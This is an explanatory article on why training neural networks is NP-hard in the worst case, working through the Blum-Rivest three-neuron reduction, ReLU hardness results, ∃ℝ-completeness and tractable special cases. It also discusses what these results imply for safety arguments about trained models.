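# Is every local minimum of a neural network's training loss globally optimal? The hardness of training and what it means for safety guarantees

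## What are local minima, global minima and NP-hardness?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function's errors small on a set of examples. Two bodies of theory describe how well that search can go. Complexity theory is the study of how much computation problems require. Its proofs show that finding the best weights is NP-hard, which means roughly that no fast method can do it for every network and every data set. Landscape theory treats the error as a surface over the space of possible weights. Its proofs show that for some networks, any point where the error is no higher than at nearby points has the lowest error on the whole surface. Both sets of proofs are correct, though they seem at first to contradict each other.

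The question matters for AI safety because some safety arguments depend on whether training finds the best weights. Some people assume that it does, and infer a system's behaviour from whatever the training rewards. Others assume that it cannot, and conclude that we learn little about an actual model from a proof about the best weights. Neither assumption is true of neural networks in general, so anyone who relies on one has to specify which networks and which data it applies to.

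### From a network to a loss surface

A network consists of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias, which counts as one more weight), and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the total z. Two activations matter most here. ReLU is max(0, z): it passes positive totals and sets negative ones to zero. A threshold unit is all or nothing, with output 1 when z is at least zero and 0 otherwise. In a layered network the outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next, so that the whole is a single nested formula, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, write as

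f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} … φ(W_1 x + b_1) … + b_{L−1}).

The matrices W hold the weights, the vectors b hold the biases, and φ is the activation.

The training loss is the average error over n training examples, each an input x_i with a desired output y_i. It is written F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)), where θ is all the network's weights, f(x_i) is the network's output, and ℓ measures the error on one example, often as a squared difference. The data stay fixed during training, so the loss depends only on the weights. It can be pictured as a terrain where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height of the ground there. Nobody can draw this terrain for billions of weights, but the same definitions of local and global minima apply.

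Gradient descent reduces the training loss F by repeatedly replacing the weights θ with θ − η∇F(θ), where η is a small step size. The gradient ∇F is the list of slopes of F, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent, so subtracting it moves the weights downhill. A threshold unit provides no useful gradient because its output has slope zero everywhere except at the jump. Practical training mostly uses variants that estimate the gradient from a few examples at a time.

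A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest loss that any setting can reach. A local minimum is a setting that no sufficiently small change improves, and it is spurious if its loss is higher than the global minimum. A point in the middle of a flat plateau therefore counts as a local minimum, so a theorem that rules out strict minima, which have lower loss than every other setting nearby, may not rule out flat ones. A global minimum may also not exist. For example, the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−yz)), a common choice for yes/no classification, is always above zero, but on data that a network can classify perfectly it approaches zero as the weights grow without limit.

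A critical point is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero. On a smooth surface every local minimum is a critical point, but some critical points are local maxima or saddle points, which are neither minima nor maxima. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, helps distinguish them by describing how the surface curves. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the surface curves downwards along some direction, and a saddle with such a direction is called a strict saddle. At a degenerate saddle the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, but some nearby points still have lower loss.

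A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. Vidal, Zhu and Haeffele explain in *Optimization Landscape of Neural Networks* that a convex function has no spurious local minima or saddles. The training loss of a neural network is generally not convex, and standard methods are then typically guaranteed to reach only some critical point. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had already raised this concern in the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, where they complained that other researchers wrote as if getting trapped were seldom a serious problem.

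### A loss with two weights

The smallest interesting case has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no activation. The network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. Train it on the single example x = 1, y = 1, with half the squared error as the loss:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Sun and colleagues use the same function, without the half, as their simplest linear network.

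This loss is not convex. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0, but the loss halfway between them, at (0, 0), is ½, so the graph rises above the straight line joining the two solutions. This happens because of a symmetry in the network. Flipping the sign of both weights doesn't change the output, which gives two equally good solutions with higher loss between them.

The critical points are easy to find. The two slopes are

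∂L/∂a = b(ab − 1) and ∂L/∂b = a(ab − 1).

Both are zero wherever ab = 1. Otherwise, both are zero only when a = b = 0. So the only critical points are the origin and the points on the curve ab = 1.

The loss is 0 on the curve, and a square cannot be negative, so every point of the curve is a global minimum. At the origin the loss is ½. For small nonzero t, it falls to ½(1 − t²)² at a = b = t and rises to ½(1 + t²)² at a = t, b = −t, so the origin is a saddle. The Hessian there has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), with eigenvalues −1 and 1, so the saddle is strict. The loss has no spurious local minimum.

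Each step of gradient descent multiplies the sum a + b by 1 − η(ab − 1) and the difference a − b by 1 + η(ab − 1). While ab is below 1, the sum therefore grows and the difference shrinks in magnitude. If the weights start exactly on the line a = −b, the sum stays zero, and with small steps the weights converge to the saddle. From any other start, they converge to the curve ab = 1 if the step size is small enough. A random start has zero probability of landing exactly on the line, but it can land close enough to make training slow. With η = 0.01 and an initial sum of one millionth, the weights spend roughly 1,400 steps near the saddle before the sum grows to about 1.

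Adding a third weight changes the loss to ½(abc − 1)². The origin is still a saddle, since the loss falls along a = b = c = t for small positive t, but it is now degenerate because every second derivative there is zero. If we instead keep two weights and put a ReLU on the hidden unit, the loss becomes ½(b·max(0, a) − 1)². Wherever a is negative, the output is 0 and the loss is ½, and small enough changes to the weights leave the loss the same. All those points are flat local minima, and they are spurious because a = b = 1 gives loss 0. Neither two-weight loss is convex, but only the one with the ReLU has spurious minima, so non-convexity alone does not create them.

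### What NP-hard means

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives an example. Four hundred students want dormitory places, but there is room for only one hundred, and the dean supplies a list of incompatible pairs who cannot both be chosen. Checking a proposed selection is quick, because a hundred students form only 4,950 pairs to look up. Finding a valid selection seems far harder, because there are about 10^96 ways to choose one hundred students from four hundred.

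P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which some algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Does a compatible selection of this size exist?" is in NP. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

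Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction is a fast translation of each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The dormitory problem can be translated into this one by linking two students whenever their names do not appear together on the dean's list. A compatible hundred is then exactly a group of one hundred students who are all linked. A fast method for finding groups of friends would therefore fill dormitories too, so if filling dormitories is hard, finding groups of friends must also be hard.

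A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. According to Fortnow, tens of thousands of problems in NP are themselves NP-hard, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them.

Theorists treat training as a yes-or-no question of whether any weights bring the loss down to a given target. To prove that this is hard, they turn each instance of a known hard problem into a training set, so that weights with low enough loss exist exactly when the original instance has a solution. The proof for a network of three neurons works this way. A method that always found the global minimum would therefore also solve the original problem, so the hardness result applies to every training method, including gradient descent and methods not yet invented.

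NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but the hard instances may be common or rare. Some instances are easy. For example, if the dean's list is empty, any hundred students will do. In Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), Fortnow observes that algorithms for problems of this kind have become so good that people rarely meet an instance they cannot solve unless they look for one. The training sets in hardness proofs are built to encode puzzles, and a collection of photographs or web pages need not resemble them.

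Hardness is also asymptotic. It describes how running time grows as inputs get larger without limit, and it implies nothing about inputs of any particular size. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm used is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to improve on exhaustive search. For the same reason, a proof that P = NP might change nothing in practice if the algorithm behind it were too slow to use.

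The reductions hold whether or not P ≠ NP, but concluding that an NP-hard problem has no fast method requires P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. Ten days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic version of the conjecture. The proofs show that computing the permanent of a matrix by additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial. The permanent is the determinant with all the minus signs removed. This does not settle P versus NP because, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), computations limited to adding and multiplying could be much weaker than ordinary ones.

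Experts differ on how soon an answer will come. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. A day later he wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report this remark and note that most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. Both men believe that P ≠ NP, so relying on that assumption is the least worrying limit on a hardness result. It is much less clear whether real training problems resemble the worst case.

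### Low loss, good predictions and acceptable behaviour

Reaching a global minimum means that training found the lowest possible loss. Whether the model generalises (does well on examples it was not trained on) and whether its behaviour is acceptable are separate questions.

The two-weight network shows that optimisation can succeed while generalisation fails. At any point with ab = 1, its output equals its input and its training loss is exactly zero. If the true rule behind the data is y = x², the network is right about its one training example but wrong at x = 3, where it gives 3 and the answer is 9. Vidal and colleagues point out more generally that the average error on the training set and the expected error on fresh data are different functions of the weights, so there is no guarantee in advance that a minimiser of one comes close to minimising the other.

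Sun and colleagues split the error on new data into three parts. Representation error comes from the limits of the architecture, and generalisation error comes from the difference between the training examples and new ones. Optimisation error is the gap between the loss that training reached and the global minimum. They divide this gap into two parts. The first arises when the algorithm has not converged, perhaps because it stopped too early. The second is the gap that would remain after it converged. A theorem that every local minimum is global removes only the second part, and only if training converges to a local minimum.

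Reaching the global minimum also doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour, because the loss may not measure what makes behaviour acceptable. Suppose a company trains a network on its past hiring decisions, and its managers habitually rejected qualified applicants over fifty. The network could reach the global minimum and predict the managers' decisions about new applicants almost perfectly, but it would then reject qualified applicants over fifty too. A network stuck at a higher loss might copy the habit less faithfully and treat those applicants better, or it might treat them worse. The loss alone doesn't determine which will happen.

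## Why is it NP-hard to train even a three-neuron network?

Backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the gradient of a multi-layer network, set off a surge of interest in neural networks in the 1980s. But it ran very slowly, and it was unclear whether this was because of the algorithm or because the training problem itself was hard. Judd (1988), in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, gave early evidence that the problem itself was hard. Judd studied the loading problem, which is to decide whether a network with fixed units and connections can reproduce a given list of examples under some choice of functions for its units. This problem is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.

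Judd's proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Honavar (1992), reviewing Judd's later book *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning* under the same title, reports that loading stays NP-complete when the network has to get only 67% of the examples right, and even when there are only three examples. Three examples can be enough because the network is part of the input to the loading problem, so the wiring, rather than the data, can encode the 3-SAT instance.

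Judd's result left open the possibility that only unusual networks are hard to train. His networks had irregular connections and needed more hidden units as the number of inputs grew, and no single network was hard for all algorithms. In 1988, Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that training is hard even for a network about as small and regular as a multi-layer network can be.

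### Two planes and a puzzle about sets

The network has n inputs, each 0 or 1. Two hidden threshold units receive all the inputs, and one output threshold unit receives their outputs. Each training example has a label, + or −. Blum and Rivest ask whether any weights make the network classify every example correctly. If the loss is the share of misclassified examples, this is the same as asking whether its global minimum is zero.

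Geometrically, each example is a corner of an n-dimensional cube, and each hidden unit outputs 1 on one side of a plane (a flat surface of dimension n − 1) and 0 on the other. Two planes divide the space into at most four quadrants, and the output unit's input depends only on which quadrant an example lies in. Suppose for now that the output unit computes AND, outputting 1 only when both hidden units do. Training then means finding two planes such that every positive example lies on the 1-side of both and every negative example lies on the 0-side of at least one.

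Blum and Rivest reduce set splitting to this problem. In set splitting, we are given a finite set and a list of its subsets, and must decide whether the set can be divided into two parts so that no listed subset lies wholly in one part. They credit Lovász with the proof that set splitting is NP-complete. A recent survey, *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026), names 3-dimensional matching as the starting point, but the original paper uses set splitting.

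The translation gives the network one input for each element of the set {1, …, n} and creates these examples:

- the origin, where every input is 0, labelled +
- for each element i, the point with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, labelled −
- for each listed subset C, the point with a 1 at the position of every element of C, labelled +

Any valid split into parts A and B gives weights that classify every example correctly. The first hidden unit has weight −1 for each element of A, weight n for each element of B, and a bias of ½, so it outputs 1 when a·x ≥ −½. At the origin, a·x is 0 and the output is 1. At the point for a single element of A, a·x is −1 and the output is 0. Every listed subset has at least one element in B, which adds n, and at most n − 1 elements in A, which subtract 1 each, so at its point a·x is at least 1 and the output is 1. The second hidden unit has the same weights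 with A and B exchanged. Both units output 1 on every positive example, and since every element is in A or B, one of them outputs 0 on each negative example. The AND of their outputs is therefore correct on every example.

**From weights to a split.** Now suppose some weights make the AND right on every example. Put element i in A if the first hidden unit outputs 0 at its point, and in B otherwise. For an element of B the second unit must output 0, because the example is negative. Call the first unit's weights a_i and its bias c. This unit outputs 1 at the origin, so c ≥ 0. If a listed subset C lay wholly in A, then a_i + c < 0 would hold for every i in C, and adding up these inequalities gives

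Σ_{i∈C} a_i + c < −(|C| − 1)c ≤ 0.

The first unit would then output 0 at the point for C, but that point is a positive example. By the same argument for the second unit, no listed subset lies entirely in B, so the split is valid.

### Two instances on three elements

Take the set {1, 2, 3} with the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The split {1, 3} | {2} works, since each subset has one element in each part. The recipe gives the first hidden unit the weights (−1, 3, −1) and the second (3, −1, 3). A unit outputs 1 when its weighted sum is at least −½:

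| Example | Label | −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ | 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | + | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | + | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1) | + | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | − | −1 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | − | 3 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | − | −1 | 3 |

Each negative example has exactly one sum below −½, and no positive example has any.

Adding {1, 3} to the list makes a valid split impossible, because any split puts two of the three elements in the same part, and every pair is now a listed subset. For the same reason, the network can't classify every example correctly. Two planes have to cut off three negative examples, so one plane must cut off at least two of them, say (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). By the inequality above, that plane also cuts off (1, 1, 0), which is positive.

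That argument assumed that the output unit computes AND. If we can choose the output weights too, these seven examples are easy to fit. The coordinates of each negative example add up to 1, and those of each positive example add up to 0 or 2. The negative examples therefore lie between the parallel planes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = ½ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 3/2, and an output unit that computes "not both" labels all seven correctly. The reduction must therefore be modified to cover the full three-neuron network.

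### Forcing the output unit to compute AND

The output unit is a threshold unit, so it cannot give one label to two opposite quadrants and the other label to the remaining two. That leaves three ways to classify all the examples correctly: one plane separates the two labels, one quadrant contains all the positive examples and no negative ones, or one quadrant contains all the negative examples and no positive ones. Blum and Rivest add six examples that rule out the first and third ways.

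The proof adds three inputs, which are zero in all the earlier examples, and six examples, which are zero in the old inputs. In the new inputs, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are positive, while (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) are negative. The origin is also positive, so this cube has three positive examples. The midpoint of any two of them is also the midpoint of two negative examples. For instance, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have the midpoint (½, 0, ½), and so do (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A plane with all the negative examples on one side has these midpoints on that side too, so it can cut off at most one of the three positive examples. Two planes can cut off at most two, so no quadrant they form can contain all the negative examples and none of the positive ones. Nor can a single plane separate the labels.

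When a valid split exists, the network can still fit the extra examples. With weights (1, 1, −1) on the new inputs, the first hidden unit cuts off (0, 0, 1), and with weights (−1, −1, 1), the second cuts off the other three negative examples. Neither cuts off a new positive example. Weights for the full network therefore exist exactly when the set can be split. For the list with all three pairs, the repaired reduction produces thirteen examples on six inputs, and no weights for the three neurons fit them.

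A single threshold unit is much easier to train, because each example imposes a linear inequality on its weights and linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time. Lin and Vitter's *Complexity Results on Learning by Neural Nets* shows that training is already NP-complete with two units, one hidden and one output, when the output unit also receives the original inputs.

### The same question for ReLUs

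Threshold units are no longer the usual choice, and Blum and Rivest left open whether their result extends to smoother activations. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, proved the first hardness result for a three-neuron network with a particular continuous activation. Some later papers cite Blum and Rivest for the hardness of training ReLU networks, but Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, argue that it is unclear how to derive ReLU hardness from the threshold result, and they give separate proofs.

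A network with a single ReLU computes f(x) = max(0, w·x), and the loss here is the squared error. If some weights fit the data exactly, the data are called realisable for that architecture, and linear programming can find such weights efficiently. Each example with a positive label y gives the constraint w·x = y, and each example with label 0 gives w·x ≤ 0. Training is hard when no exact fit exists and the method has to choose which examples to get wrong.

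Manurangsi and Reichman encode that choice with set cover, the NP-hard question of whether some k sets from a list together contain every element. The ReLU has a weight w_j for each set and two auxiliary weights, u and v. The examples ask for the following outputs, where ε is a very small positive number:

- max(0, u) = 1, and k + 1 copies of max(0, v) = ε
- for each element, max(0, u + the sum of w_j over the sets containing it) = 0
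- for each set, max(0, v + w_j) = ε

Given a cover by k sets, we can set u = 1, v = ε, and w_j = −1 for each set in the cover and 0 for the others. Every element is in at least one of the chosen sets, so its example has output 0 as required. The example for each chosen set has output 0 instead of ε, which adds ε² to the error, so the total squared error is kε². Conversely, any weights with total squared error at most kε² give a cover by at most k sets. The sets with w_j below −v must cover every element, because an uncovered element would add at least 0.49 to the error. There are at most k of these sets, because each adds ε² to the error.

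Finding a nearly optimal fit can also be hard. Manurangsi and Reichman prove that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of (nm)^{1/poly log log(nm)} of the lowest squared error, where n is the number of inputs and m the number of examples. This factor grows faster than any power of log(nm). The result doesn't cover methods that are allowed a fixed additive error.

**Two or more ReLUs.** When the outputs of two ReLUs are added, even an exact fit is hard to find, which can again be shown using set splitting. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1998 reduction by Vu that, for two units, uses nearly the same points as Blum and Rivest. The point for each single element is labeled 1, and the point for each listed subset is labeled 0. For the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the weights (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) fit all five examples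 exactly. Adding {1, 3} makes an exact fit impossible. Each of the three elements needs a positive weight in at least one of the two units, so two elements have positive weights in the same unit, and the output for that pair is above 0.

Vu's argument relies on adding the ReLUs' outputs. Goel and colleagues add training examples that no network with a subtracted ReLU can fit, which lets them prove the result for any fixed number k ≥ 2 of ReLUs with output weights of either sign. Manurangsi and Reichman had already proved the two-ReLU case by a reduction from 3-SAT.

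Training remains NP-hard even if we know in advance that the data are realisable. If a fast method always found an exact fit when one exists, we could run it on any dataset for its guaranteed time and check whether the weights it returned fit. That would decide whether the data are realisable, which is NP-hard. Finding weights whose error is within some factor of the lowest is also NP-hard, because the lowest error on realisable data is zero, so those weights would have to fit exactly.

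Boob, Dey and Lan (2018), in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, prove that training is also NP-hard when Blum and Rivest's network has a ReLU at all three neurons. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether two planes can confine the positive points to one quadrant, adding two inputs and twelve examples. If such planes exist, each hidden ReLU can output how far a point lies beyond one of them. The output neuron subtracts a large multiple of these distances from 1 and sets negative totals to zero, so it outputs 1 inside the quadrant and 0 on every negative example. Most of the proof shows the converse, that such planes exist whenever the network can fit the data. This is harder than for threshold units because a ReLU's output can take many values.

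All of these results fix the architecture before the data arrive, but they ask different things of the weights:

| Architecture | NP-hard question | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden threshold units, threshold output | Do any weights classify every example correctly? | Share of examples misclassified | Blum and Rivest |
| One ReLU | Do any weights bring the error down to a given target? (Also hard within the factor above.) | Squared error | Manurangsi and Reichman |
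| Sum or difference of k ReLUs, for fixed k ≥ 2 | Do any weights fit every example exactly? | Squared error | Goel and colleagues |
| Two hidden ReLUs, ReLU output | Do any weights fit labels of 0 and 1 exactly? | Any loss that is zero only for an exact fit | Boob and colleagues |

### One architecture, every dataset

These are worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, no fast method finds the best weights for any of these architectures on every dataset, but a particular dataset can still be easy. The thirteen examples above, for instance, have a fixed answer that took only a few lines of argument to find. Goel and colleagues call their own training sets "pathological". Honavar objected in 1992 that Judd's theorem measures difficulty by the size of the network and the number of examples, and so does not account for any regularity in the data that could make training easier.

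The theorems also don't cover what happens to a dataset when the network changes. A third hidden unit is enough to fit the thirteen examples. Each of the three elements then has its own plane, with weights (−1, 3, 3), (3, −1, 3) and (3, 3, −1) on the original inputs. The first two units keep their earlier weights on the new inputs, the third ignores those inputs, and the output unit computes AND of all three. In general, though, Blum and Rivest state that training remains NP-complete for k hidden threshold units feeding an AND, even if k grows as fast as n². Hard datasets for such a network must be larger, because k planes can always cut off k negative examples one by one.

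Other changes to the network do make training easy. When it has as many hidden ReLUs as there are training examples, a fast randomised algorithm from Boob and colleagues fits the data exactly. Blum and Rivest studied a three-neuron network whose output unit computes XOR, meaning that it outputs 1 when exactly one hidden unit does. Training that network is NP-complete if inputs can take three values, but a single threshold unit can replace it. If the unit receives the inputs' pairwise products as extra inputs, it can classify every dataset that the XOR network can, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. This works because the XOR of two threshold units depends only on the sign of a product of two linear expressions, which expands to a weighted sum of the inputs, their pairwise products and a constant.

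## How far does the hardness reach, and which assumptions does it rest on?

The hardness proofs for very small networks encode a puzzle in data with many inputs, and they require the method to return weights for one prescribed architecture. One could therefore try to avoid the hardness by using data with few inputs, rounding the weights to a few digits, choosing a more convenient architecture, or accepting any model that predicts well. Some of these approaches work, but mostly for networks far smaller than the ones people use. The theorems that rule out the others rest on different assumptions, one of which was refuted in October 2026.

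### Few inputs or few neurons

Blum and Rivest's reduction gives the network one input for each element of the set, so its hard datasets have many inputs. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, prove that training a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even with two inputs, for both ReLUs and threshold units. In these instances, the number of hidden neurons grows with the size of the puzzle.

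If both numbers stay fixed, training takes polynomial time. In 2018 Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee gave an algorithm that finds the global minimum for one hidden layer of k ReLUs and a single output. With n examples and d inputs, its running time is about

2^k · n^{dk} · poly(n, d, k).

For fixed d and k, this is polynomial in n, but it grows exponentially with the number of neurons and the number of inputs.

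The formula comes from counting cases. Each hidden ReLU is active on the examples that lie on one side of a plane, and a plane can divide n points in only about n^d ways. The algorithm tries every combination of divisions for the k neurons and signs for the k output weights. It doesn't need to try different sizes for the output weights, because the hidden weights can absorb them, since b·max(0, z) = max(0, bz) for positive b. With the divisions and signs fixed, the network's output is linear in the remaining weights, so minimising the squared error is a convex problem that standard methods can solve.

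These counts grow quickly with the number of neurons and inputs. A line can divide 1,000 points in the plane into an active and an inactive set in at most 999,002 ways. Two hidden neurons therefore give about 10^12 combinations, and ten give about 10^60. With ten inputs instead of two, a single neuron gives about 5 × 10^23.

The exponent of n contains d. A method that took 2^d · n³ steps would be much better, and NP-hardness does not rule it out. W[1]-hardness in d does, under a stronger assumption called FPT ≠ W[1]. If a problem is W[1]-hard in d, then a method that solves it in f(d) · n^c steps, with c fixed and f any function, would give a similar method for finding k mutual friends among n people. The assumption is that no such method exists for finding mutual friends because the exponent must grow with k, as most complexity theorists believe.

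Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier, in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, prove that training is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs to the network. Their result covers a wide range of losses, including the number of examples the network gets wrong and the largest error on any one example, so changing the loss does not help much. If we ask only for an exact fit, linear programming finds one for a single ReLU, but Froese and Hertrich prove that the problem is still W[1]-hard with four ReLUs or two threshold units.

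They also find that if the network has to compute a convex function, some algorithm runs in f(d, k) · n^c steps, where the exponent c is fixed. A network computes a convex function when, for example, it adds up its hidden ReLUs with no negative output weights. This could help with data that should follow a convex curve, but most training data give no reason to expect one.

### When the best weights cannot be written down

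Problems in NP have solutions that are quick to check. The best weights of a network may not be quick to check, because they are real numbers, which can have endless digits. For such problems theorists use the class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. It consists of problems that can be translated into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger.

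Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved in 2021 that training is ∃ℝ-complete when the architecture is part of the problem. This means training belongs to ∃ℝ and is as hard as any problem in it. Bertschinger and colleagues extended the result in 2022 to fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, two inputs and two outputs. The data in their construction have only 13 different labels, and the question is whether any weights fit them exactly.

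Systems of equations can have solutions that are hard to write down. The equation x² = 2 has no solution among the fractions, and even whole-number solutions can be extremely long. Suppose x₀ = 2 and each of x₁ to x₃₀ is the square of the number before it. These 31 short equations have one solution, in which x₃₀ is 2^(2^30), a number with more than a billion binary digits. If fitting a dataset amounts to solving a system like this, nobody can check the best weights quickly by writing them out. Bertschinger and colleagues construct datasets of ordinary fractions that only irrational weights can fit exactly. Some other short proof that good weights exist might still be possible, so ∃ℝ-completeness suggests but does not prove that training lies outside NP.

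The second output matters because a hidden neuron's own weights can absorb the size of only one output weight. In a network with one output, the hidden weights can therefore absorb the sizes of all the output weights, and the convex problems in Arora and colleagues' algorithm have solutions that are fractions of moderate length. When a neuron feeds two outputs, one of its output weights still multiplies unknown weights, and polynomial equations can be built from such products.

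It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Hamm, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Oracle Separations for $\mathbb{R}PH$*, have the impression that ∃ℝ-complete problems are typically harder than NP-complete ones. General-purpose solvers find provably optimal solutions to huge instances of many NP-complete problems, whereas the fast methods for ∃ℝ-complete problems are mostly forms of gradient descent, with no guarantee of reaching the optimum. Yet they name neural network training as an exception that people solve well enough at enormous scale, and credit redundant architectures, diverse data and decades of accumulated tricks. These successes do not conflict with the theorem, because solving a problem well enough does not mean solving it optimally.

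### Weights with finitely many digits

Computers store weights with a limited number of digits. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, therefore restrict training to rational weights whose bit length is at most polynomial in the problem size. Training is then NP-complete at any depth for ReLUs and other piecewise-linear activations. Checking proposed weights takes polynomial time again, but finding suitable weights remains hard in the worst case.

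Polynomial activations such as z² can make the numbers in a deep network very long. Squaring a number roughly doubles its length, so thirty layers of squaring can turn a ten-bit number into one with more than ten billion bits. A ReLU never lengthens a number, and multiplying by a weight adds only about as many bits as the weight has. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that training with any polynomial activation of degree two or more is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic formula. Computing a particular binary digit of the gradient is also #P-hard. Keeping the numbers small in magnitude does not help, because the difficulty is in their digits.

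The paper's title suggests that this might help explain why practitioners prefer ReLUs, but the evidence is weak. The #P-hardness proof for training uses an artificial loss that picks out one digit of a huge number, and the result is weaker for a more common loss. The hardness also disappears if the network rounds each activation to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Doron-Arad and Mossel acknowledge both points and add that their methods do not classify smooth activations.

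Their result on the sign of a single component of the gradient is even less certain. They show that a fast method for finding this sign is unlikely to exist, but they rely on work by Bürgisser and Jindal that assumes an unproved conjecture about polynomials. Hamm and colleagues give indirect evidence that Bürgisser and Jindal assumed too much.

### Choosing a convenient architecture

Someone who is free to choose the architecture can pick one that is easier to train. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) gives a polynomial-time training algorithm for every ReLU network of fixed size in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron. Such a network may have several hidden layers and several outputs. Each hidden neuron can absorb the size of its single outgoing weight, so after the first layer only the signs of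 the weights are left to choose, and the algorithm avoids having to optimize products of unknown weights.

Brand and colleagues also show how to convert any other network of fixed size into one that their algorithm can train. The new network has the same depth and can compute everything the old one could. One way is to give each neuron its own copy of every neuron that feeds it, but the copies multiply from layer to layer. A network with ten hidden layers of ten neurons and one output would need ten billion neurons in its first layer after the conversion. The exponent in the running time also grows with the size of the network, so the result settles a question about tiny networks, but the algorithm is of no use for large ones. They describe the complexity of training fixed-size networks that don't meet the condition as a prominent open question.

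Networks with no nonlinear activation are easier to train if every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The output then depends only on the product of the weight matrices, and a standard form of regression finds the best product. Removing connections can make the problem ∃ℝ-hard, because it restricts which products are possible. Brand and colleagues identify a class of sparse linear networks that avoids this hardness, including every linear network with a single output. In such a network, one can divide the neurons among the inputs and outputs so that a separate weight controls each input's effect on each output it can reach, which reduces training to ordinary linear regression.

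Finding the smallest network that does the job can also be hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard to determine how few hidden neurons suffice to approximate a target function within a set tolerance, when the target is itself given as a ReLU network. This holds for any fixed number of inputs d, even one. The proof turns a logic formula into a target that needs no hidden neurons if the formula has no solution and at least d + 2 if it has one. A network without hidden neurons can only approximate such a target by outputting zero everywhere. The hard part is therefore telling whether the target is close to zero, so the theorem is as much about analyzing a given network as about designing a small one. It does not rule out methods that find a network somewhat larger than necessary.

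### Accepting any model that predicts well

The hardness theorems about training all concern proper learning, where the method must return weights for the prescribed architecture. In improper learning, the method may return any model that predicts new examples well. The goal has to be accuracy on new examples because a lookup table would fit the training set perfectly.

Improper learning is sometimes much easier. For example, a single unit can replace Blum and Rivest's XOR network if it takes products of the inputs as extra inputs. The usual NP-hardness proofs also do not apply to improper learning, because they recover the puzzle's solution from the weights of a particular network, and a different kind of model does not have those weights.

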